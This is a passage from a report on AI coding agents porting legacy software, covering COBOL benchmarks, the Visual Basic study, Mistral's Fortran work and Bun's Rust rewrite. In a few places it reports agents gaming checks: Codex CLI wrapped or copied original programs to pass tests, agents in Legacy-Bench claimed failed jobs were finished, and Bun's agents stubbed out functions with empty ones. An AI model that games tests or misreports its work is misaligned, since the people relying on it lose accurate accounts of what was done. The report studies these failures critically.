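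Three engineers, each with more than ten years of COBOL experience, then rated summaries of 200 sections from real business systems without knowing which model had written them. On a four-point scale, CoSTAR averaged 3.20 for accuracy and 3.08 for completeness. A model about 30 times its size, which the company already used, scored 3.06 and 2.85. A score of 3 means mostly accurate, or covering most of the essential information. Summaries of this quality would help somebody who has the code open beside them, but nobody should build a payroll from them alone. (The comparison did not include the strongest models of 2026, which may well do better.)

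Lin and colleagues also told the model that explains data fields not to infer unstated business meaning. This is sensible because a model that infers reasons will sometimes make them up. But the explanation of the transfer screen would then mention the five digits and not why the limit exists.

### A simulator with no tests

Agents can also learn about a program by running it. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) describes a job for a European energy operator that wanted to move a reservoir simulator from Fortran 77, a scientific language standardized in 1977, to modern C++. The simulator had no test suite. Its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and code comments, and its variable names had at most six characters.

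Mistral, a French AI company, first built a way to compare the Fortran and C++ versions. The operator's reservoir engineers picked out the critical intermediate points, and agents added code to the Fortran program to save its internal values there, so that they could check whether the C++ version produced the same ones. This partly made up for the missing tests.

To document the whole program, Mistral drew a tree showing which routines call which. More than a hundred agents then worked upward from the routines that call nothing else, so an agent describing a large routine could build on descriptions of the smaller ones it calls. Each agent could consult the old PDFs and submitted its text as a proposed change to the code repository. Another agent then reviewed the change.

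The rewriting took three attempts. Mistral first let agents work alone for a week, with one agent per routine. The result worked, but it kept the old structure and looked like Fortran in C++ syntax. The company then organized the agents into teams with a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer. The code got much better, but the agents eventually ran into bugs they couldn't fix, and nobody was there to help. In the third attempt, a person ran the agents module by module, a reservoir engineer approved each design, and people reviewed the finished code. Mistral has moved 40,000 of the simulator's 300,000 lines this way. The company does not say how long the work took in total.

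Missing documents and tests are therefore less of an obstacle than they used to be, if the old program still runs and doesn't depend much on anything else. Mistral calls this a favorable starting condition and warns that programs tied to external systems, or containing physics "documented nowhere", would be harder. A bank's ledger runs, but it exchanges files with card networks, regulators and dozens of other internal systems. A team would have to copy or imitate those connections before agents could experiment freely.

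### Anthropic, IBM and the cost of understanding

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic argued that modernization had stalled for years because understanding legacy code cost more than rewriting it. It said its agents could now do most of the exploration and analysis, so teams could modernize a COBOL codebase in "quarters instead of years". IBM's shares fell 13% in one session, according to the newsletter *The Invisible Codebase*.

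IBM replied the same day, in the article by Thomas mentioned earlier. Thomas wrote that the language was a smaller problem than redesigning the data, replacing the systems the program runs on, and matching the mainframe's speed and reliability.

Anthropic gives no figures for its claim about cost, and the best available figures do not support it. At Kalohia's manual rate, analysts could work through 3.4 million lines in 10,886 hours. Even at $150 an hour, that would cost about $1.6 million, far less than the budgets of the large replacements described above. The rate may be too optimistic, and analysts could work through the code without establishing what it is for. Still, if reading the code had been the main obstacle, banks could have paid people to do it long ago.

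IBM has the stronger argument about replacing whole systems, but the earlier projects support it for reasons that Thomas does not mention. Those reasons include the advisors' know-how at Phoenix and the old records at Commonwealth Bank, which had little to do with the mainframe's speed or security. Thomas also treats the engineering around the code as if AI would not affect it, but rewriting job scripts, database calls and message formats is also programming that agents can speed up. Leaving a platform is still difficult, which is a reason to budget for the move.

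The two companies mostly agree on the narrower point. Thomas writes that a social insurance organization used IBM's own AI tool to cut the time it took to find superfluous code from about eight hours to nearly 30 minutes. He concedes that roughly 40% of COBOL runs on Windows, Linux and other systems outside the mainframe, where the argument about IBM's platform hardly applies, though the Micro Focus survey implies a much smaller share. Anthropic leaves regulatory requirements, business priorities and the choice of what to move first to the customer's staff. "Quarters instead of years" is plausible for analyzing and rewriting a codebase, but nothing in the post shows that it holds for a whole replacement.

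### What agents can recover and what people must decide

Knowledge missing from the code has often left traces in job logs, support tickets, old emails and the data itself. An agent with access to these sources could find many of those traces. It might notice, for example, that somebody changes the same field by hand on the last Friday of every month. The table shows which gaps an agent could probably fill and what people would still have to do. It is a judgment based on the cases above, since none of them tested agents on all these sources.

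| What nobody has written down | Where an agent could look | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| What a calculation does, including its rounding | The code, data definitions, compiler settings and trial runs | Little, if the old system still runs |
| Which programs and rules are still in use | Job and transaction logs covering a year or more | Decide whether to keep rules for rare emergencies |
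| Manual workarounds | Support tickets, hand-made corrections in the data, interviews | Decide whether the new system should take them over |
| Operators' habits, such as restarting a job that always fails | Scheduler and console logs, shift notes, interviews | Confirm which habits still matter |
| The legal reason for a rule | Statutes, contracts, union agreements, old change requests | Have a lawyer or the responsible agency approve the reading |
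| Whether an odd result is a mistake or a policy | Complaints, past corrections, the dates of code changes | Choose whether to keep it, and answer for the choice |

Agents could make the biggest difference in interviews. A small team of analysts can't talk at length to 2,000 pay advisors. Agents could question all of them in a week or so, compare the answers with the code and go back to the people whose accounts conflict. But this works only while the advisors still have their jobs and are willing to talk, and people who expect the new system to replace them have little reason to help. An institution that depends on one or two experts near retirement, like many of the UK banks in the Baringa survey, should do the interviews now, even if it doesn't plan to replace any software for another five years.

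Studying the old system can't settle some questions. Canada's pay rules are on record, in the union agreements and in the software. An agent could list all 80,000, find the ones that overlap and work out how many employees would lose money under a simpler version. It still couldn't adopt that version, because the employer and the unions have to agree on it. Similarly, if a bank finds it has been rounding interest against its customers for thirty years, someone with the authority to commit the bank has to decide whether to carry on, change the rule from now on or pay the money back.

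An institution can put off many of these decisions by porting the old system faithfully, including rules that arose by accident. This used to require more programming, because developers had to write and maintain code for every odd rule, but agents reduce that work. The three Dayforce extensions that the Office of the Auditor General of Canada examined cost almost C$4 million a year, which is trivial in a C$4.2 billion project and avoids years of negotiation. Agents may therefore lead institutions to keep more of their old rules.

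## Translating the code in controlled tests

Once a team knows what the old system does, it can start writing the new one. A faithful translation has to reproduce details that the old code doesn't mark as important, many of which involve arithmetic.

Suppose an account holds $1,275.00 and earns 4.5% a year. One day's interest is 1,275 × 0.045 ÷ 365, or about $0.157. A COBOL field with two decimal places drops the extra digits and stores 0.15, unless the programmer added the word ROUNDED.

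A port can get all the syntax right and still change the answer. The obvious Java version keeps the interest as a floating-point number, 0.15719 and so on, and rounds it to 0.16 when it posts the amount to the account. The program compiles, runs and prints a believable figure. On five million accounts like this one, the bank pays out an extra $50,000 a day. (With a normal mix of balances only about half the accounts would gain a cent, so the cost would be nearer $25,000.)

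Tidying up the code can also change the answer. Suppose the old program calculates the daily interest rate, stores it in a field with six decimal places, and then multiplies it by the balance. COBOL keeps 0.000123 and drops the rest, so an account with $100,000 earns $12.30 a day. If a programmer combines the two steps into one, the new program will pay that customer $12.32.

File formats require just as much precision. Many mainframe programs store money as packed decimals, which fit two digits into a byte, and text in EBCDIC, a character code that few other computers use. The program that receives a file often finds each field by counting bytes, so if one record is a byte short, the program can misread everything after it. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) describes a test task based on a system that calculates what railroads owe each other for the use of freight cars.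 The agent has to repair four COBOL modules, write a fifth, and produce three files with records of exactly 44 or 52 bytes.

### Tests on COBOL

*Legacy Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) with hundreds of tasks in six old languages, 46% of them in COBOL. Tchourakov and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid. Agents get one attempt at each task and never see the tests that decide whether they passed. As of April 2026, 12 combinations of model and agent had scored between 16.9% and 42.5%. The same models scored above 70% on two popular benchmarks of modern programming.

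COBOL was the hardest language. GPT-5.3 Codex, the best model overall, passed 34.8% of the COBOL tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 18.1%. Migration was the hardest kind of work. Agents did about twice as well at writing new functions as at migration, and about twice as well at fixing bugs as at writing new functions. They rarely succeeded in moving COBOL to Java, Rust or C++.

Tchourakov and colleagues blame much of this on the lack of error messages. When a Java program fails, it usually reports where. A COBOL program with a misplaced digit runs to the end and produces output that looks fine. In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, which made the totals wrong, but 24 of the 29 tests still passed. In 97% of failures, the agent reported the job finished. A team porting a working payroll program has an advantage because it can run the old program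 and see that the deduction should be $125.

Translating out of COBOL is also easier than translating into it. In *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on COBOL and had it translate short programming exercises. It got up to 84% right from COBOL to Java and 35% from Java to COBOL, where general-purpose models scored close to zero. Those were old models such as GPT-4o, so their scores are a poor guide to late 2026. The gap between directions still makes sense, since models are trained on far more Java than COBOL. COBOL-to-Java translation probably went so much better here than in Factory's tasks because these exercises had no byte-exact files.

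*Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* introduces two tests that OpenAI built to measure the progress it announced in October 2026 with COBOL and other languages. In the first, MultiLangBench, a model has to build a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages, and the engine must be compatible with SQLite, a small database used in phones and browsers. In the second, a model has to move existing COBOL programs to another language and preserve their behavior. The COBOL test is much closer to what a bank needs, because SQLite is public and thoroughly documented, whereas nobody outside the bank has seen its ledger.

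Vals AI, which has no model of its own to promote, includes ten COBOL programs in its Code Migration test. Some are open source, and others are synthetic business systems with batch jobs and stored data. The model is given the source code and has to rewrite each program in Java, and its score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes. COBOL counts for a quarter of the published overall score, and 30 command-line programs in other languages count for the rest. Vals AI also publishes the command-line scores, so readers can calculate the COBOL scores.

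That subtraction gives Claude Sonnet 5.5, the leader on October 29, 2026, a score of about 70% on COBOL. Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model that costs less than $1 per program, get about the same score, even though the four models' scores on the command-line programs range from 37% to 70%. The most likely explanation is that they all pass nearly every test on seven of the COBOL programs and almost none on the other three. Those three may be much harder, or their tests may be faulty. (Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark with one that has revised tests.) Either way, the best models no longer do better than the cheap ones at rewriting a self-contained COBOL program in Java.

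### Larger programs

How well agents handle large programs matters more for a bank with millions of lines to port. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on rewriting 21 open-source projects in another language, ranging from a 14-line web service to a 211,000-line calculator. The researchers, who work at the company Modelcode AI, adapted each project's own tests to work on a program in any language and hid them from the agents. They ran two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, each in its maker's own agent and in the open-source agent OpenCode.

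On projects under 10,000 lines, the new versions passed 91.3% of the tests on average. They passed 66.9% on projects of 10,000 to 50,000 lines and 15.3% on larger ones.

On the large projects, the agents often stopped early. OpenAI's agent, Codex CLI, wrote 1,059 lines to replace a 122,000-line program that builds websites. Agents rewriting a task manager typically covered 10 to 12 of its 52 or more commands. Each agent had four hours per project but used between 16 and 39 minutes on average, so time was not the main limit. Some projects also needed specialist knowledge, such as the symbolic algebra that the big calculator depends on, which no agent wrote successfully.

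On medium-sized projects, a single mistake could make an otherwise good translation fail most of its tests. One agent's rewrite of a tool that counts lines of code was off by one, which made 96% of the tests fail. Another agent's version passed every test. Other errors resembled the half cent of interest. Go and Rust accept slightly different search patterns, so both GPT-5.2 versions of a tool that scans code for leaked passwords passed fewer than 6% of their tests.

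Running all four agents on every project and keeping the best version of each would raise the average on medium-sized projects from 66.9% to 98%. The average on large projects would rise only from 15.3% to 27%, because all four agents left out most of the program.

In an early trial, Li and colleagues did not explicitly forbid shortcuts, and Codex CLI scored 99.5% on ten projects. On five of them it had written a thin wrapper that ran the original program, and on two it had used existing libraries or copied someone else's project. It wrote in its log for one project that running the old program "feels like cheating". A bank that compared only outputs could accept such a wrapper as a finished port and find out later that it still needed the mainframe.

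Agents do much better when they have more time and something to check their work against. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with the AI evaluator METR, tests whether models can recreate 25 programs without seeing their source code. The model can run the original program any number of times, read its documentation and try the new version on some of the tests. Epoch AI holds back about a third of the tests on average, so a model can't pass by memorizing the right outputs. A program counts as solved only if the new version's output matches the original's exactly on every test.

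One of the programs is gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, but gotree still counts as unsolved because they failed one test, on an obscure command for editing dates.

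Epoch AI says MirrorCode is not fully solved. Epoch AI now ranks models only on the 15 medium-sized and large programs, with three attempts at each task and up to seven days per attempt. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

Some institutions have lost the source code of programs they still run, so an agent rebuilding those programs would have to work without it, as in the gotree test. For institutions that still have the source code, the gotree result probably understates what an agent could do, because the agent could read the code.

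### A business system in Visual Basic

The programs discussed so far are all either public or written for a test. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) tried an agent on a private system that more than 200 clients use to run shopping malls. The system has been in use for over twenty years and is written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. Alves is the engineer who maintains it.

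The researchers picked 12 features from two add-on modules, one that bills stores for water and energy and one that handles purchasing. Six features were simple, mostly screens for editing lists of brands, colors and the like. Four were of medium complexity and two were complex, with about 6,600 and 11,900 lines of code. Alves went through the old code by hand and listed 331 things the new versions had to do: 160 rules and 171 database operations.

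In April 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used the Opus 4.6 model to rewrite each feature in C#. It got the old source code, a template for the new program, written instructions and a single prompt. It could revise its work during the session, but nobody told it what it had missed. The new features used the old database, so the researchers didn't have to move any data. Alves then ran both versions, compared what they stored and checked each rule. A second engineer also judged the rules and agreed with Alves on 149 of the 160.

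| Features | Overall equivalence | Database operations | Rules | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 simple | 92% | 100% | 83% | $1.66 | 2 min 48 s |
| 4 medium | 81% | 77% | 85% | $4.97 | 6 min 42 s |
| 2 complex | 47% | 51% | 42% | $10.23 | 7 min 38 s |

Across all 12 features, the agent reproduced 70% of the list. Of the 100 items it got wrong, 94 were missing and six were badly written. The largest group, 42 items, belonged to neighboring functions such as data imports, reports and email notices, which the agent left out even though it had their code.

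Some omissions would have done real damage. In the old purchasing module, a large request stays pending until the right managers approve it, and the system emails them to ask for approval. The new version saved the request as open and never sent the email. In another feature, the old code updated a record if it already existed and added a new one if it didn't. The new code always added one, so the database filled with duplicates.

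Where programmers had put a rule mattered as much as how complicated the rule was. The agent did slightly better on rules in the medium features than in the simple ones, because three of the four medium features kept their rules together in well-organized files. In the simple features, some rules were in the code for a button or a screen. For instance, the old brand list hid invalid entries because the screen loaded only brands with an ID above zero, and the agent left that condition out. Decades-old business software is full of rules like this, so the study's results are more worrying for banks than they might seem from the 92%.

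The 47% rests on only two features, each of which the agent attempted once. The study is most useful for what it shows about cost. The experiment took 59 minutes of agent time and cost $50.29. At that rate, a single pass over both modules, with their 523,000 lines, would cost about $730. Ten passes, including several by agents that only look for missing rules, would cost the company about $7,300, so a sensible team would run more than one. Alves and colleagues also cite earlier research in which rounds of human feedback made migrated code significantly more faithful.

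### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Models and date | What the agent had to work with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoMod-Bench (Li and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, early 2026 | The source code | 91% of tests passed on small projects, 15% on large ones |
| Legacy-Bench (Factory) | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and others, April 2026 | Source files and a written task | 17% to 42.5% |
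| Visual Basic study (Alves and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6, April 2026 | The source code and a template | 92% on simple features, 47% on complex ones |
| MirrorCode, gotree only (Epoch AI) | Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | The running program, its documentation and some of the tests | 2,000 of 2,001 tests passed |
| Code Migration (Vals AI) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 78 others, October 2026 | The source code | 70% of tests passed by the best model |

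Much of the difference comes from the age of the models. Vals AI ran several generations of models on the same test. On the command-line programs, GPT-5.4 passed 24% of the tests, GPT-5.5 passed 37% and GPT-6 Astra passed 68%. Factory had already tested GPT-5.4 in April 2026, so the score nearly tripled in well under a year. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 passed 35% and Opus 5.5 passed 66%. RepoMod-Bench and the Visual Basic study used models even older than Opus 4.7, so their scores of 15% and 47% don't reflect the state of the art in December 2026.

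Feedback probably matters about as much. Opus 4.7 came close to a perfect copy of gotree when it could check its work against many of the tests, but it passed only 35% on the Vals AI programs, where it saw no tests. The two sets of programs also differ in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. But Factory's results fit the same pattern: agents did best at fixing Java bugs because they could see from the error messages what had gone wrong. An institution porting its own software should expect conditions closer to MirrorCode's, because its agents can check their work against the old program. Hidden tests are still useful at the end, to catch an agent that has tailored its code to the visible ones.

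How the tests are scored explains some of the rest. Vals AI gives credit for each test passed, and GPT-6 Astra passes at least half the tests on 89 of the 120 command-line migrations. But in a comparison that included Astra and Opus 5.5, only Claude Fable 5 reproduced any of these programs completely, and it did so for six of the 120. A bank can't use a ledger that passes 70% of its tests, or even 99%, so it needs to know whether the agents can find and fix the remaining failures, which one-shot scores don't measure.

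The same model can score very differently depending on the tasks. GPT-5.4 completed about 40% of the tasks in Legacy-Bench, where COBOL migrations rarely worked, but by the subtraction described earlier, it scored nearly 70% on Vals AI's COBOL programs. Factory's tasks have more of the packed decimals and fixed-length records that real mainframe files contain. Factory sells help with such work, so it has some reason to choose hard tasks, but these look realistic.

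Memorization could raise scores, because most of these programs are open source and a model may have read the original code, or even someone else's translation of it, in training. Epoch AI screened its programs for this. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorization and failed on some that did, so memorization can't explain most of the results, though it may explain part of them. Models would get no such help with a private ledger, and some of the weaker results came from the Visual Basic system, which was also private.

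As of late 2026, a leading model working from the source code alone gets roughly 70% of a mid-sized program's behavior right on the first attempt, usually for less than $70. Even an older model could produce a nearly exact copy of a 16,000-line program when it had the original program to compare against and about a day to work. Agents can port much larger programs when engineers direct them and supply a good test suite, as with Bun's million lines.

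### What the tests leave out

None of these tests includes a whole institutional system. Most of the programs read some input, produce some output and stop. Li and colleagues chose only projects that a tester could operate through typed commands or web requests, which excludes anything with a graphical screen. Vals AI's COBOL set includes batch jobs and stored data, but on a small scale. Factory only approximates the mainframe's job scripts, its CICS transaction manager and IBM's old IMS database. The Visual Basic study used a real business database, but the researchers deliberately left it unchanged.

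These tests barely cover the problems created by a bank ledger's scheduler, shared databases and outside connections. For example, if two payments reach the same account in the same millisecond, the new program has to leave the right balance. The scores also depend on correct output rather than speed, so a port could do well even if its nightly jobs took thirty hours to run.

Cognition (2026), a company that sells coding agents, says batch jobs make up 30% to 50% of COBOL migrations and suit agents well, because an agent can feed a job known inputs and revise the new version until the outputs match. In April it argued that agents could not yet migrate live transaction systems on their own, because there was no isolated copy to experiment on and no clean set of inputs and outputs. This slightly overstates the problem, since banks keep test copies of their transaction systems and engineers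 can record live requests and replay them. But building a realistic copy takes a lot of work, and a company that sells agents has little reason to exaggerate their limits.

Links between programs also make small errors matter more. Suppose a bank ports 300 nightly jobs, and each new job has a 99% chance of being exactly right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 300 are right is 0.99^300, or about 5%. On average, three jobs would be wrong, and each would pass its mistakes on to the jobs that run after it.

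## Rewrites that coding agents have completed

Benchmarks mostly measure what agents do alone. In real projects an engineer plans the work, watches it and steps in when it goes wrong. Agents supervised this way have finished ports of software that people use every day, and the best documented is the port of Bun.

Bun runs JavaScript programs, installs packages, runs tests and bundles code for websites. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Bun's programmers sometimes got this wrong, so Bun crashed or leaked memory. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. Sumner has worked for Anthropic since it bought Bun in December 2025 and describes the move to Rust in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

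### Size, time and cost

Published figures for Bun's size range from about 530,000 lines to a million because they count different things. Sumner counts 535,496 lines of Zig before the port, excluding comments. A tally in cracauer@'s FreeBSD forum thread *AI and Rust triggers* gives 574,563 lines of Zig code and 732,281 lines of Rust, or 711,112 and 929,213 with comments and blank lines. By that tally, the program grew by a bit more than a quarter. The million is the number of lines the merge added to Bun's repository.

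The port took 11 days, from May 3 to May 14, 2026, with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. An outside customer would have paid about $165,000 for the model use. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. At $300,000 per engineer, that comes to $900,000. By this estimate, agents cut the cost to less than a fifth and the time to about a thirtieth. Both comparisons leave out Sumner's own time and the work after the merge.

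The time saved probably matters more than the money. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz describes how rewrites by hand usually go. A team expects to need nine months, but other programmers keep adding features to the old program, so after nine months the team still has six months of work left. An 11-day port leaves little time for the old program to change, even at an agency like the IRS, whose software needs updating every year.

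### The procedure

Anthropic has based a general procedure on Bun's port and several others. The first step is to build a judge, a set of tests that works on both the old and new programs. Bun's programmers had already written its tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests worked on both versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made about 1.4 million separate checks. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls these tests a crucial factor in the port's success. A team whose tests depend on the old program's internals has to rewrite them first. It should then run the judge on the original program, which ought to pass, and on a deliberately broken copy, which ought to fail.

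The second step is to write translation rules. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide of about 600 lines. The rules kept the old program's structure so that people who knew the Zig code would recognize the Rust. Rust code must also specify which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory and for how long, which the Zig code did not state. Agents worked this out by tracing memory use through the code and recorded the answers in a table for the translators. Other agents looked for errors in the table.

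Sumner then tried the rules on three of Bun's 1,448 Zig files. One agent translated the files by following the rules, another translated them as an experienced Rust programmer would, and a third proposed new rules based on the differences. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through the program. Anthropic advises throwing trial translations away, since their only purpose is to improve the rules.

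For the full translation, Sumner ran 64 agents at a time. One agent translated each file, two reviewed the translation for mistakes, and another corrected them. The reviewers worked in separate sessions so that they would not share the translator's bias toward accepting the code. The first attempt went wrong after about two minutes because the agents were sharing a working copy and used commands that hid or erased each other's changes. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents among four copies. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. This stage took about two days, according to Orosz, and none of the code worked at the end of it.

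Next, the program had to compile. Untangling circular dependencies in the code revealed about 16,000 errors, which the agents fixed mostly overnight. Some agents cheated by replacing a function that wouldn't compile with an empty one, or by writing a long comment to excuse a workaround. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

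No one could compare behavior until then. The agents first got Bun to print its version number, then got its main commands to run, then worked through the tests. The first full run had failures in 972 test files. Two days later the number was down to 23, and a day and a half after that every test passed on Linux. Mac and Windows followed. By Orosz's timings, the agents spent about five days on the tests, more than twice as long as they spent writing the code.

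Throughout the port, Sumner corrected the instructions and left the code to the agents. When reviewers find the same mistake in many files, Anthropic advises adding a sentence to the rules and having agents translate the affected files again. This should suit COBOL well, because an agent that rounds up a half cent in one interest calculation has probably done it in hundreds. A single rule about rounding would fix them all, and a person could check that rule in a minute.

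### After the merge

Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside its coding tool, Claude Code, on June 17. Sumner said "barely anyone noticed". Willison found the new version number and the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code. The first stable release for other users was *Bun 1.4*, on August 20 (Sumner and colleagues, 2026).

The 11 days of porting were about a tenth of the time from the first day to the stable release. Before that release, the team ran 11 rounds of security review and set up continuous tests that feed Bun's parsers random input. It also added many features, so the port alone did not need all of that time. An institution considering a similar port still has reason to plan for months rather than days.

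Most of the nineteen regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one place, the Zig program added a file to a list and checked the result in a single line. The Rust version put that step inside a check that the compiler removes from the released program to save time, so the file was never added and pages stopped refreshing properly for some web developers. The version that Bun's own programmers used for debugging still worked.

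Another regression occurred because an agent had written a placeholder value of 64 where the old code used 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some projects needed. A third regression made an update screen show the package name oxfmt as "oxfmtr".

Nineteen regressions in 732,281 lines is about one per 38,500 lines. At that rate, a port of the 3.4 million lines in Kalohia's study of a financial company would have about 90 regressions. This is only a rough estimate, because a line of COBOL can do more or less than a line of Rust, and the nineteen are only the regressions the team knew about in July. *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) fixed another 202 issues in September, but its release notes don't separate old bugs from any the port introduced.

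The port also still had some deeper faults after it passed the tests. In *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*, michaellady (2026) used AI agents to audit the public code and the port's working documents. The audit should be read with some caution because one of its main criticisms has already had to be withdrawn. It describes how Bun's agents searched for Rust code that broke the language's rules on shared memory and, by reading the machine code, found 23 places where the compiler had turned such code into wrong instructions. By michaellady's count, the agents fixed 22 and missed one. The tests alone probably would not have revealed these faults.

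### Andrew Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, thinks the tests are weak evidence. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests can catch everything wrong with a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley had fallen out with Sumner well before the port and writes with open hostility, but the question is good.

Part of the answer is that a port has an easier standard to meet. Bun's tests had to find only enough of the differences between the Rust and Zig versions to make the Rust version no worse, not every bug in it. Many of the old bugs were also memory errors, which tests often miss and Rust's compiler often catches. But the tests leave the same behavior unchecked in both languages. Michaellady points out that the agents never ran the two versions side by side on new inputs, so they could not see differences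 in behavior that the tests didn't cover. Kelley's objection has more force for a bank, because a calculation that is off by half a cent is not a memory error and no compiler will reject it.

Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, so "unreviewed" is slightly unfair. But nobody read all of it, which would take more than eight days at a line a second without a break. Liu (2026) notes that the code was merged six days after Sumner formally proposed it, with approvals from two bots and none from the one human reviewer on the list. Liu worries that when the program fails, nobody will know where to look. Keeping the old structure reduces this risk, since people who understood the Zig code can follow the Rust.

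Kelley also disputes some of the claimed benefits, arguing that the extra speed came from a compiler feature Zig had always supported and that much of the reduction in Bun's file size came from other engineering work. Sumner's account supports the second point. Kelley adds that Bun's team had said in calls that it did no fuzzing (testing with random input), while Sumner writes that the team was already fuzzing the Zig version around the clock. Both could be right if the fuzzing began after the calls. These complaints are more about whether switching to Rust was worthwhile than about whether agents can port a large program. On the latter question, Kelley writes, "I didn't think the technology was there", but concedes that Sumner did it.

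AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as serious engineering, citing the written rules, the trial on three files and the hostile reviews. This answers the charge of carelessness but not the question about the tests. Better evidence comes from *We put Bun's Rust rewrite in production on Prisma Compute*, by Prisma, a database company that runs its customers' programs on Bun. It describes a test that reads the same file repeatedly. The Zig version passed 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 reads and eventually crashed, while the Rust version stayed near 118 megabytes through 4,096 reads. Database connections that used to freeze when a sleeping server woke up also recovered. Prisma limits its conclusion to its own workload and says the translated code still needs review.

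A commenter in a Zig forum thread, also titled *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, argues that $165,000 bought only a first draft, because a rewrite by hand would have produced code that made proper use of Rust. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is still in sections that turn off some of the compiler's memory checks, and Sumner plans to reduce this share gradually. The full cost is certainly higher than $165,000. But for a bank that mainly wants to get off an old platform, an accurate copy in an awkward style could be worth paying for if its own programmers can maintain it.

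### Ports without Bun's test suite

Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic's Labs group, had no existing tests to reuse for the weekend port mentioned at the start. He wanted to move an internal tool from Python to TypeScript because building it for release took about 30 minutes. Claude wrote a short script that ran seven realistic tasks on both versions and compared the results, and Krieger treated any difference as a bug. The agents ported the whole program three times. Krieger threw away the first two attempts, which few teams would have done with a port written by hand, and used what went wrong to improve the instructions.

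Claude then designed a larger set of tests and ran it on four consecutive nights, fixing what failed. These runs found small problems that the seven tasks had missed, but they also made the whole job take longer than a weekend. One step of the build now takes two seconds instead of eight minutes. Anthropic concludes that a team without tests can have an agent write them. This works only for behavior that the tests cover. A payroll system could handle seven ordinary pay cases correctly and still miscalculate pay for an employee who changes jobs in the week that a union agreement takes effect.

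Andreas Kling, who leads the new web browser Ladybird, used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to move part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, as Willison reports in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (2026). Kling chose what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The new code had to produce the same output as the old, byte for byte, at two stages of processing, and Kling found no regressions. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks, while doing it by hand would have taken Kling several months.

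Kling's method looks safer than Sumner's, but his port was too small to prove it. At Bun's rate of one regression per 38,500 lines, Sumner's method would also average less than one regression in a 25,000-line port. The difference in pace is clearer, since Sumner's agents produced nearly thirty times as much code in May as Kling had in February, in slightly less time. Newer models explain some of that difference, and Kling's closer supervision probably explains much of the rest.

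These cases come from people who succeeded and wanted to talk about it. Anthropic says its developers ported ten code packages in a month, but does not say how many attempts they abandoned. It describes the worst case as deleting the new code and starting again, which leaves outsiders little evidence of the failure.

### "Five years in two weeks"

Several technology companies have used AI to move their tests from one testing library to another. This is easier than porting a program because the product customers use stays the same. It is also dull work that companies tend to put off for years.

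OpenAI published a case study saying that the software company Asana had "cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks" using Codex, for about $12,000 instead of $6 million. Gergely Orosz, in *We need to talk about migrations with AI*, asked Asana's Dan Ubilla where those numbers came from. Asana had started the job in 2024 and had already converted about a quarter of its more than 4,000 files. The rest were low priority. Asana expected to finish in roughly five years if engineers worked on the files in spare moments, and nobody had planned for a team to spend five years on them. Asana got the $6 million figure by multiplying a generous guess at the time per file by the number of files left and an engineer's hourly pay, with some time added for cleanup.

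The home-rental company Airbnb did a similar conversion in 2025. It had estimated that 3,500 files would take one engineer 1.5 years, or a little under an hour per file, while Asana's $6 million works out at about 13 hours per file. At Airbnb's rate, Asana's remaining 3,000 or so files would have taken one engineer about 15 months. Asana reported a week and a half of engineering effort. If the two companies' files were about equally difficult, the agents still saved more than 97% of the labor, but the cost saving falls from the claimed factor of 500 to about 30.

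Airbnb's project took six weeks with much weaker models. Its software converted 75% of the files in the first four hours and reached 97% after four more days of improved runs. Engineers then spent a week finishing the last 3%, starting from the AI's attempts. That was longer than the first 97% took, not counting the time Airbnb spent building the software. At Uber, two engineers using AI tools moved 600,000 tests to a new version of their testing library in four months, changing 1.25 million lines.

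These figures suggest that the years saved in similar announcements about bank or government systems often include time when nobody would have been working. That waiting is part of the problem with legacy systems, as with the Defense Department's unfunded plan for its contract system. If agents make a job cheap enough to start, they can save years of delay as well as labor.

### What the projects had in common

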